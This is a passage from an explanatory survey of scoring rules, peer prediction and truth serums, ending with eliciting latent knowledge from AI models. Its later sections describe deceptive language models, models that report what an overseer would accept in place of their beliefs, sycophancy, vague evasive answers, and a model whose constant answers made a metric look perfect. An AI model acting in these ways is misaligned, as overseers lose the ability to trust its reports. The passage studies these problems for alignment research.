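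*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) applies randomised decisions to markets in which people trade assets, giving each trader the same expected payoff as they would get from a separate prediction market for every action. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has experts report simultaneously, so that none knows which decision the combined reports will produce. Under certain conditions on their beliefs, each expert then considers every decision possible, and the organiser can choose without randomising.

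### Giving the expert a share in the result

The company can always take the best action if it accepts learning less. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the expert recommend one action and forecast its value, and pay her with shares in the company's result. A fixed share is enough to make her recommend the best action. To find out how good she thinks that action is, the company can sell shares to her at rising prices.

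Suppose a full share pays $1 if the funded project succeeds, and the price rises steadily from zero for the first sliver to $1 for the last. An expert who believes the chance of success is p buys slivers until the price reaches p. She then holds a fraction p of a share, which costs her p²/2 and is worth p² on average by her estimate, so she expects a profit of p²/2. That is 18 cents if she recommends A and 2 cents if she recommends B, so she recommends A. Her purchase of 0.6 of a share reveals her forecast.

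Doubling these payments gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used to train a language model. She prefers the project most likely to succeed because this reward includes a full point for success.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, leaving aside some edge cases, every proper scheme for rewarding an expert's recommendations amounts to giving or selling her shares. Such a scheme can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but not about anything else in the result. If one project is certain to earn $50 and another is equally likely to earn nothing or $100, the company can't also pay the expert for saying which kind she is recommending. That payment would lead her to favour projects with predictable results. She also has no incentive to be accurate about the projects she rejects.

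The expert's shares must pay out whichever project the company picks. Chen and Kash repeat an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a trader gains by misreporting in a market that violates this condition. The market puts project A at 80% and project B at 30%, while the trader believes the correct figures are 80% and 75%. An honest correction earns her nothing, because the company still picks A. If she raises B to 81%, the company picks B and she expects to gain about 0.20 for improving B's forecast. Nobody who shares her beliefs can then profit by correcting 81% to 75%, since that would switch the decision back to A.

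Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when a company consults several experts, in general none of them can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, so they can't bet against it. The company also can't pay experts according to how much they change its estimate, as a market scoring rule does, so an expert whose information proves useless may still expect a profit. And the company must be able to put a value on every result, which is easier for a firm's profits than for a public policy.

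### Experts with an interest in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who cares about the decision based on her forecast as well as her payment. Suppose a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a rented hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and the rental is worth 0.10 points to her. If she believes the chance is 30%, reporting 50% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04 points but gains her the 0.10 from the rental. This benefit depends on her report, unlike a stake in an event she can't affect.

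The mayor can correct for this by subtracting 0.10 from the forecaster's score whenever the town rents the hall. If the mayor knows the value of each decision to the forecaster only to within a range of 0.01, and always subtracts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by lying. Under the Brier score, she would expect to lose more than that if she misreported her belief by more than ten percentage points. A smaller lie changes the decision only when her belief is close to the threshold, where the mayor has little reason to prefer either venue. Boutilier's proof assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, which is reasonable for rain but not for the success of a project.

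### When the forecast changes the event

A published forecast can change the chance of the event it predicts. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. Researchers call such forecasts performative. If f(r) is the chance of the event once the forecast r is public, a fixed point is a forecast with f(r) = r, so it equals the event's chance after publication. If f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point.

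A forecaster who wants the highest expected score will usually report something else. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 21% plus 0.3 times the published forecast:

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (fixed point) | 30% | 0.790 |
| 15% (best score) | 25.5% | 0.799 |
| 0% | 21% | 0.790 |

If she lowers her forecast by one percentage point from the fixed point, it is wrong by 0.7 points, which reduces her expected score by only 0.00005. But the lower forecast also reduces the chance of a run by 0.3 points, which makes the event easier to predict and raises her expected score by about 0.0012. The weak penalty for small lies is harmless in most schemes, but here it lets her gain by misreporting.

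Setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives a formula for her error:

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − 1/2).

The slope f′ measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. In the example, the slope is 0.3 and the best report is 35 points below 50%, so the error is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points. The error cannot exceed half the largest slope.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule has this problem for some f, even when f has only one fixed point. If f is a random smooth function, then under mild conditions the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%.

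They also give a bank-run example with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, where

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

If a forecaster announced a 10% or 90% chance of a bank run, either forecast would match the actual chance after the announcement, and either would have an expected Brier score of 0.91. But she can get a higher expected score, 0.946, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes its chance 94.6%. That forecast would be only slightly too high, but it would probably ruin a bank that a forecast of 10% would probably have saved.

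For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can make the error as small as she likes. Under a proper rule, the error is the slope of f times the slope of the convex curve from the first section, divided by how sharply that curve bends. An exponential curve keeps this ratio small everywhere. However, holding the error to one percentage point when f has a slope of 0.3 requires the penalty for a small lie to be about 150 times larger at 67% than at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee needs stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

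They simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and randomly chosen linear effects. In the 948 runs that finished, the best report was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.15 from the fixed point. These are toy cases, and real forecasts could typically have much less influence.

Another approach is to stop the forecaster from taking her influence into account. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a model to predict what happened after its previous forecast. In the first example, a forecast of 50% leads to a 36% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 36%, the one after is 31.8%, and later forecasts approach 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points, and that prediction markets come close to fixed points if each trader is small. These methods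 don't select for good fixed points over bad ones. In the example with three fixed points, retraining leads to 10% if the first forecast is 50%, but to 90% if it is 70%.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson (2024) observes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a forecast affects events through people's reactions to it. The organiser can therefore ask for a separate forecast for each way she might react. This removes the direct influence if her list of reactions is detailed enough, but it brings back the problem of the two projects, because the predictor can now influence which reaction she chooses.

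Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and pay each one her own score minus the average score of the others, on the chosen action only. If all of them are honest, everyone expects zero whichever action the organiser takes, so nobody gains from a more predictable one. For each action, the organiser believes the most favourable forecast she receives, then takes the action that looks best. With two predictors who both know that the true chances are 60% for A and 20% for B, the possible lies unravel as follows:

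- If one predictor reports 10% for A, the company still funds A because the other reports 60%. The liar expects to lose 0.25.
- If both report 10% for A, the company funds B and both expect zero. Either could gain 0.25 by reporting 60% for A, which would make the company fund it.
- If both report 70% for B, the company funds B. Either could gain 0.25 by reporting 20%, because the other's forecast keeps the decision the same.

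Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a set of reports from which no predictor gains by changing only her own), the organiser takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. No symmetric scheme without this zero-sum scoring guarantees this. Unlike with shares, the organiser doesn't have to build her preferences into the payments, and she never has to choose a bad action on purpose.

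The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and it can fail if one knows more than another. Othman and Sandholm's example shows this if the market is replaced with a rival who reports 80% for A and 30% for B. A predictor who believes the probabilities are 80% for A and 75% for B, and who can guess her rival's mistake, again gains about 0.20 by reporting 81% for B. The organiser then takes the worse action. The scheme is therefore better suited to copies of one AI model than to human experts, who are worth consulting together partly because they know different things.

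Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice of action. Under ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but eventually less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

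In a second experiment, Hudson began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice, and made two slightly different versions of the same network by randomly switching off some of its units. Zero-sum training between the two versions reduced the manipulation more, and faster, than training in which predictions had no influence. When the two versions made identical predictions, zero-sum training did no better than training without influence. Hudson takes the results as evidence that differing information doesn't lead to dishonesty, but two versions of one network share most of their information, so this is a mild test of the assumption.

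## Scoring answers when the truth is never observed

The schemes in the last section need a result for at least the action the organiser takes, but many questions never produce one. Nobody observes the true quality of a restaurant or an essay, so an organiser who wants honest ratings can only compare each person's rating with other people's.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to be good or poor. A diner enjoys her meal 85% of the time at a good restaurant and 45% of the time at a poor one. An organiser asks diners whether they enjoyed their meals, and pays each one $1 if her report matches another diner's. Two reports match 62.5% of the time if everyone is honest, but they always match if everyone says "yes".

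A diner has a reason to lie even if everyone else is honest. After a bad meal, she thinks the restaurant is probably poor, but she gives the other diner a 54% chance of having enjoyed his meal, so she is more likely to match his answer by saying "yes" than "no".

### Using one report to predict another

These probabilities come from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, who proposed a method they called peer prediction. The organiser treats each report as evidence about what another rater will say. She works out the forecast that the report implies, and pays the rater according to a strictly proper score of that forecast. With the Brier score, the payments are:

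| Her report | Implied chance that the other diner says "yes" | Payment if he says "yes" | Payment if he says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 71% | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| "No" | 54% | 0.78 | 0.71 |

After a bad meal she expects 0.751 from an honest "no" and 0.720 from a false "yes". The honest answer has the higher expected score because the forecast implied by "no" is the one she believes. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the organiser's arithmetic and thinks the other diner is honest.

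The organiser has to know how common good restaurants are and how often diners enjoy their meals at each kind, and the diners have to share these beliefs. Their experiences must be independent once the restaurant's quality is fixed, and a good meal must imply a different forecast from a bad one. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings. They also show that the organiser can get people to make the effort to form an opinion by multiplying all the payments. In this example the multiplier has to be large, because someone who says "yes" without eating there expects only 0.011 points less than an honest diner. If the visit costs a diner 50 cents' worth of effort, each point has to be worth about $46.

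Honesty is only one of the equilibria. If everyone always says "yes", nobody gains by answering differently, and each diner earns 0.92, compared with an average of 0.78 when everyone is honest. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, cite an experiment on peer prediction in which people settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

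### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, rewards answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her information score is

ln(actual share giving her answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. She also receives a prediction score, which is a proper score for her predicted shares. With many honest diners, the restaurant example gives these results:

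| | Good restaurant | Poor restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying "yes" | 85% | 45% |
| Average predicted share | 68% | 61% |
| Information score for "yes" | +0.22 | −0.30 |
| Information score for "no" | −0.73 | +0.38 |

A diner who had a bad meal thinks there is a 79% chance that the restaurant is poor. Her bad meal leads her to expect 46% of diners to say "no", while those who enjoyed their meals expect only 29%, so she can predict that "no" will be more common than the average prediction. She therefore expects a score of +0.15 from saying "no" and −0.19 from saying "yes", although she thinks most people will say "yes".

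The organiser no longer needs to know the probabilities, but the respondents must still share starting beliefs, and there must be many of them. If everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, the information score is ln(1) = 0. More generally, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) prove in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that if all members of a large group apply the same rule to their own experiences, independently of one another, their expected information score can't exceed what honesty would earn. A dishonest group can still equal the honest score, for example if everyone reverses their answer.

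If the prediction score and the information score have equal weight, everyone's total scores add up to zero, so an honest group scores no higher on average than a unanimous one. Giving the prediction score less weight makes the honest group score higher.

### Comparing agreement across questions

An organiser with many similar questions can measure how much agreement would arise without any knowledge, and subtract it. Suppose two people each label a batch of photographs as showing a tumour or not. The payment for a photograph that both have labelled works as follows:

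1. Add one point if their labels for it match.
2. Pick a second photograph that the first person labelled and a third that the other person labelled.
3. Subtract one point if those two labels match.

| What both people do | Agreement on the same photograph | Agreement across photographs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label honestly | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
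| Toss separate coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverse every honest label | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |

In symbols, the expected payment is the sum over the possible labels k of

P(both say k) − P(the first says k) × P(the second says k).

This is zero whenever the two raters' labels are independent. The organiser needs no probabilities or predictions from the raters, but the questions must be similar enough for the comparison across them to be fair.

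### Correcting for a peer's errors

The payments so far measure how well a report fits other reports. Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rules estimate the score it would have received against the truth. Write e₁ for the chance that a peer says "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ for the chance that he says "yes" when the truth is "no". For a probability report r and any proper score S, the organiser pays

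[(1 − e₀)·S(r, 1) − e₁·S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the peer says "yes", and

[(1 − e₁)·S(r, 0) − e₀·S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if he says "no".

This works like the adjustment in the randomised wagering scheme, which corrected for an outcome reversed with a known probability. Her average payment again equals the ordinary score she would get against the truth. The correction becomes very noisy when her peers are inaccurate. If she reports 80% and both error rates are 45%, the two possible Brier payments are 3.66 and −2.34.

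Liu and Chen estimate the error rates without knowing any true answers. They use the share of "yes" answers, how often two people both say "yes" to the same question, and how often three people all do. Suppose the truth is "yes" for 60% of questions, e₁ is 20% and e₀ is 10%. The three figures are then 52%, 38.8% and 30.8%, and no other error rates would produce all of them. If the organiser doesn't know the 60%, she can estimate that as well, but she has to know whether "yes" or "no" is more often true. Otherwise she can't distinguish honest people from people who reverse every answer.

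With enough questions and people, honesty is then the best strategy even if others are dishonest, as long as their reports contain some information and each person uses the same strategy on every question. If all the others give constant answers, the organiser can tell from the estimates and pays nothing.

The method also assumes that people's errors are independent, which may be its weakest point. Liu and Chen tested it on seven sets of human judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Of the fourteen estimated error rates, eleven were too low and none was too high, as we would expect if people tend to make the same mistakes. For skin lesions, the true rates were 29% and 43%, and the estimates were 13% and 29%. The estimated Brier scores were typically off by about 0.04 to 0.14. In a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants, the estimated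 scores followed the true ones closely.

### Cheap signals and duplicate accounts

People can also agree on something that is easier to judge than the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, credit Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown with showing how badly this damages peer prediction. In their example, students grade essays that are good or bad, well or badly written, and long or short. Good essays are well written 80% of the time, and bad ones 20% of the time, but length has nothing to do with quality. A grader judges quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length every time. Under the rule that subtracts agreement across questions, their numbers imply these payments:

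| What all the graders report | Agreement on the same essay | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 |

Graders who ignore quality and report the length earn six times as much. Even a lone grader among honest colleagues would earn slightly more, 0.096, by reporting on the writing. The organiser would get worse grades as a result, because a majority vote of nine honest graders is right about quality 90% of the time, while nine who judge the writing are right only about 80%, however well they agree.

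Prelec's method gives graders no information score for judging length, since everyone can predict everyone else's answer. But it still gives them about twice as high a score for judging the writing as for judging quality. Surrogate scores also fail here, because graders who all judge the writing look like accurate judges of quality.

Kong and Schoenebeck assume that careful graders know what careless ones would say. They ask each grader for her own opinion and, optionally, for the grades that someone would give after looking only at the length or the writing, and pay for information beyond those low-effort signals. In a simplified version, the organiser knows how long and how well written each essay is, and subtracts agreement across essays that match on both. Graders who report the length or the writing then earn nothing, while those who report the essay's quality earn 0.05. The organiser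 has to know which low-effort signals exist, or give each grader many essays and infer the signals from the reports.

Duplicate accounts make coordination easier. If the organiser pairs two accounts held by the same rater, she can toss one coin per photograph and give the same label from both. She earns 0.50 without looking at the photographs, compared with 0.30 for honest work. Random pairing among thousands of raters makes this rare, but she can still double her pay by copying her honest labels into a second account, as in the paid forecasting schemes.

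Prelec's method is vulnerable to large blocs. Suppose someone who has never visited the restaurant holds 50 of 100 accounts, says "yes" from all of them, and predicts that 82.5% will say "yes". The other 50 people are honest and don't expect the bloc, so "yes" looks surprisingly common. With equal weights on the two scores, she expects to gain about 0.08 points per account, or 4 points in total, which the honest people lose.

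| Method | If everyone says "yes" | If everyone reverses the answer | If everyone reports an easier signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | Highest possible payment | Same as honesty | Can beat honesty |
| Peer prediction | Can beat honesty | Less than honesty in the restaurant example | Can beat honesty |
| Bayesian truth serum | Zero information score | Same as honesty | Can beat honesty on the information score |
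| Agreement across questions | Zero | Same as honesty | Can beat honesty |
| Surrogate scores | Zero | Less than honesty if the organiser knows which answer is more often true | Can beat honesty |

The best protection is to mix in questions with known answers, where the organiser has any. In a review of truth serums, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple and intuitive methods may be easier to test and apply. The experiment by Danz and colleagues supports this, because payments based on a proper scoring rule confused many students even with only one forecaster.

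### Why copies of one AI model make poor peers

Copies of a language model have learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes, so a shared misconception works like a signal that takes little effort to get. Suppose the answer to half of a set of yes-or-no questions is "yes". Two copies that are right 70% of the time but agree on 95% of the questions earn 0.45 under the rule that subtracts agreement across questions. Two unrelated models that are right 80% of the time and err independently agree on 68% and earn 0.18. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Denisov-Blanch and others, *Consensus is not verification*, which found that polling language models gave no consistent gain in accuracy and could amplify shared misconceptions.

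Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer to the same question. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the probability doubles, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores because it only has to predict text.

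Their 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and they used the correct answers only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers and an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as a judge. The answers came from four copies of one model, and only one copy was instructed to deceive, so most of the peers were honest.

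The mix of peers also mattered in the evaluation experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were.

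Qiu and colleagues found more generally that peer prediction detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. They suggest that a strong expert can work out most of an answer by itself, so another model's honest answer helps it less. Judges showed the opposite pattern, and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The trend for peer prediction remained when the researchers tested models from three families and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, to check that the method wasn't just rewarding similar answers.

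The method's success also varied by subject. Average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer who used the method on general knowledge without checking it first could therefore reward wrong answers. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't rule out collusion among the models.

Mytsyk and colleagues deliberately used copies to make a model report what it believes even when a user disagrees. They trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on true-or-false questions that came with a user's opinion. For each question, the model wrote 64 replies, each containing an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Each reply's reward was its Bayesian truth serum score within the group.

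Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the 100 test questions, and afterwards on 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion present and fell by two points without it. Of four other models, only one improved significantly on these questions, and only with the prompt used in training.

That model, Phi-3, later began giving the same answer to every question. An opinion can't change a fixed answer, so the measure of success looked perfect even as accuracy fell to about 50%. Mytsyk and colleagues had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version of the model. SmolLM3 also began giving the same answer to every question when they rewarded only the information score.

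The truth serum's incentives may not have caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions, which gives the model no direct reason to change its answers, still cut the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score. Ordinary training on examples with correct answers did slightly better than the truth serum with about one eightieth of the computation, so the method makes sense mainly where no correct answers are available. Even there, it rewards the model for reporting its own belief, so training would preserve any error in that belief.

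## Getting a model to report what its overseers cannot check

An AI model may know things that its overseer, the person or program that judges its answers during training, can't check. The peer methods in the last section need informants who make independent mistakes, so copies of one model make poor informants. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a single model to report its beliefs honestly even when nobody can confirm them. They call this problem ELK.

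### A belief reporter and a verdict predictor

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and the owner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good. Some videos look good only because a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The model must represent the trick somewhere in its internal state, or it couldn't predict the video, so the owner wants to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

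To make this possible, the owner adds a reporter, which uses the model's internal state to answer questions. He trains it on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer, and hopes that it will also answer honestly about harder ones. But two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A belief reporter translates what the model has worked out about the vault into words. A verdict predictor works out what the overseer would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. (Christiano and colleagues call these the "direct translator" and the "human simulator".)

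| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Overseer's verdict | Belief reporter | Verdict predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft with a faked video | No | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenes like the first two, both reporters get every answer right. If the data include even one faked video labelled "yes", only the verdict predictor matches that label, so training favours it. Careful labelling removes this bias, but the two reporters then score equally.

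### What a proper score elicits

Asking for probabilities and using a proper score doesn't break the tie. The developers have to score the report against something, and all they have is the overseer's verdict. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the diamond is there and a 95% chance that the overseer will say it is:

| Report | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the verdict |
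|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The score is still proper, but for the event that the overseer says "yes", so the best report is the model's probability for that event, q. The model's belief about the diamond matters only if it affects q. Write p for that belief, a for the chance that the overseer says "yes" if the diamond is there, and b for the chance that he says "yes" if it is gone. Then

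q = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

If the developers know a and b, and the two differ, they can correct the score in the same way as the surrogate scores in the last section. But when tampering is undetectable, a and b are equal, so the verdict contains no information about the diamond and the correction would divide by zero.

Developers who can establish the truth for a random sample of questions can score the model on those alone. The model then does best by answering honestly every question that the sample might include, just as experts do best by being honest when the organiser gives every action some chance of being chosen. But if the model can recognise questions that no audit could settle, the score gives it no reason to answer those honestly.

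### The impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of facts, decisions and rewards with arrows showing what influences what. A fact is latent for the developers if they can't observe it. The reward can't depend directly on a latent fact.

They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes be honest but wrong, as will one who ignores good linesmen because he mistakenly thinks they have taken bribes. An honest answer gives the listener less information than a probability would, since a model can honestly say "the diamond is there" whether its confidence is 51% or 99%.

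Friedl and colleagues cite Heinrich's proof that no scoring rule elicits the most probable value of a continuous quantity. If a question has a fixed list of possible answers, however, the zero-one score elicits the most probable one, and their argument relies on this. They also prove that if a model's observations determine the answer, a sufficiently capable model is truthful whenever it is honest.

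An overseer's mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the overseer makes such mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible expected reward predicts the overseer's verdicts instead of reporting what it believes. Random mistakes do less harm. If the overseer mislabels one answer in ten at random, the most probable verdict is still the correct answer, so an honest model still earns the highest expected reward.

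Their main theorem assumes that the overseer makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. The proof is short:

1. Consider two goals, which are to say what is true and to say what the overseer would accept.
2. In every training situation, both goals favour the same answers.
3. A model that pursues the overseer's approval therefore earns full reward in training.
4. If training is indifferent between models that are equally capable in this sense, it may produce that one.
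5. In a situation where the overseer would be wrong, this model gives the wrong answer too, although it may know better.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption, in the fourth step, that training is "indifferent" between models. Training is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that assumption, one dishonest model with a perfect training record is enough to prove the theorem, and the verdict predictor is an obvious example. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the bad result is, so training could still produce an honest model 99% of the time.

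Friedl and colleagues summarise the result more broadly, saying that no training based on feedback and behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the proof doesn't cover methods known to favour some models over others that earn the same reward. Such a method might favour quick or simple reporters, check the consistency of answers that nobody has labelled, or use signals from the model's internal activity. It might also start from a model that developers have good reason to think is already honest.

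### Ways to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues looked for such preferences by playing a game in which one person proposes a training method and another describes a case where it would fail. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, later ran a contest for more proposals, and the last row of the table comes from its *ELK prize results*.

| What training would reward | Why this might favour the belief reporter | How it could fail |
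|---|---|---|
| Little computation | It can reuse what the model has already worked out | Translating a very complex model may take more work than imitating a person |
| Working with few other models | It depends on the details of this model's internal state | A verdict predictor could memorise the model and give nonsense with any other |
| Consistency across many scenes | A verdict predictor treats each scene separately | It could learn to look consistent to a human checker |
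| Answers that vary with the model's internal state | The truth can vary while the video stays the same | It could use the internal state to pick plausible answers at random |

The methods might still work in practice, since these failures show only that they aren't guaranteed to. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however training shaped the model. They considered their objection to consistency checks "very far from watertight", and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

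*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) aims to make a model that predicts its evaluator's verdict predict a better evaluator's verdict instead. During training, the model is told how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. In use, it is asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. The model then has to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained with to one it has never had, and more than one extrapolation may fit the training data.

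*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a model that must explain its observations with explicit statements about hidden facts. Training penalises the model if the probabilities of these statements are inconsistent, which should make it harder to offer a plausible explanation that doesn't support the conclusion. The paper claims only a partial answer to ELK, because the model could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

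### Earlier ways to game a score, with an overseer as judge

Several problems from earlier sections return when a model is scored by an overseer's verdict instead of the outcome. Suppose the overseer reads several replies and keeps the one he finds most convincing. If each reply has a 5% chance of being a falsehood that he would prefer to any true reply, he keeps a falsehood 40% of the time with ten replies and 96% of the time with 64. As with best-of-k scores, more attempts help only someone who can recognise a correct answer.

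A penalty for wrong answers can also encourage silence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so that answering is better than declining only when the chance of being marked right is above 75%. The model assigns a 90% probability to someone having tampered with the camera, but only 5% to the overseer agreeing. Reporting the tampering then loses 2.8 points on average, declining to answer earns zero, and saying that all is well gains 0.8. If the model has learned to avoid outright false statements, its best remaining option is to decline.

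A model can also evade the question by writing vaguely. "The sensors show no sign of a problem" is true whether or not the diamond is there, and a hurried overseer may count it as a report that the diamond is safe. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that a supervisor who sees only text and has limited means of checking can't distinguish an honest system from one that makes things up plausibly. Training can shape every feature of the text, including how confident it sounds. The paper therefore recommends giving the supervisor signals that the model can't control independently under standard training.

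The best answer may also depend on who is asking. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical model that, when asked for an important insight, replies "All problems are caused by your outgroup", because it calculates that the questioner will probably believe it. In the vault example, a verdict predictor might report 95% to a trusting owner and 40% to a suspicious insurer, while a belief reporter would tell both 10%. Asking the same question on behalf of different people can expose a verdict predictor, and the experiments on users' opinions in the last section used a similar test. But a verdict predictor trained to satisfy one fixed grader would pass this test, because it would give everyone the same answer.

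Comparing several samples from the model has the same weakness, because ten samples that all predict the same overseer's answer will agree whatever has happened to the diamond. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) points out that training methods described as rewarding "self-consistency" often reward only this kind of agreement, without checking whether the model's probabilities for related claims are consistent with one another.

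### Do stated probabilities match decisions?

People's actions sometimes reveal their beliefs, and researchers can compare a model's decisions with its stated probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models patient descriptions from four medical datasets. In one chat, a model stated the probability that the patient had a condition. In a separate chat, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide. The researchers used 200 patients from each dataset and asked each question five times.

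They tested whether the decision contains information about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 24 of those 40 have the disease, compared with 6 of the other 60, the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the model evidently used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the probability.

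All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test, though often by a small amount. Using a model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models moved towards a positive diagnosis as their stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly did, six were compatible with a flat or rising pattern, and one violated that pattern.

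The test for missing information requires the patients' true conditions, so an overseer can't run it on the questions ELK is about. Yamin and colleagues also say that a sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. A verdict predictor would pass if it based both its decisions and its reports on the overseer's opinion.

### Checking answers against each other

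An overseer can check forecasts for consistency without knowing the true answers. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. Changing both to 50% improves the total Brier score whatever happens, as it did for the two colluding forecasters who believed 40% and 60%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tried ten such checks on language models. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on an event and its opposite in more than half of cases, where a failure meant an error at least as bad as giving 50% to the event and 60% to its opposite. Some checks also indicated which models were accurate. One of them compares the probability that two events both happen with the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this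 check correlated with the Brier penalty at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for every contradiction in a set of forecasts at once. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate chat. They calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting at those odds. In one especially incoherent set, a model gave two neighbouring ranges chances of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. Someone who bought the two parts and sold the whole would be certain to make 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or 1.1 cents per dollar.

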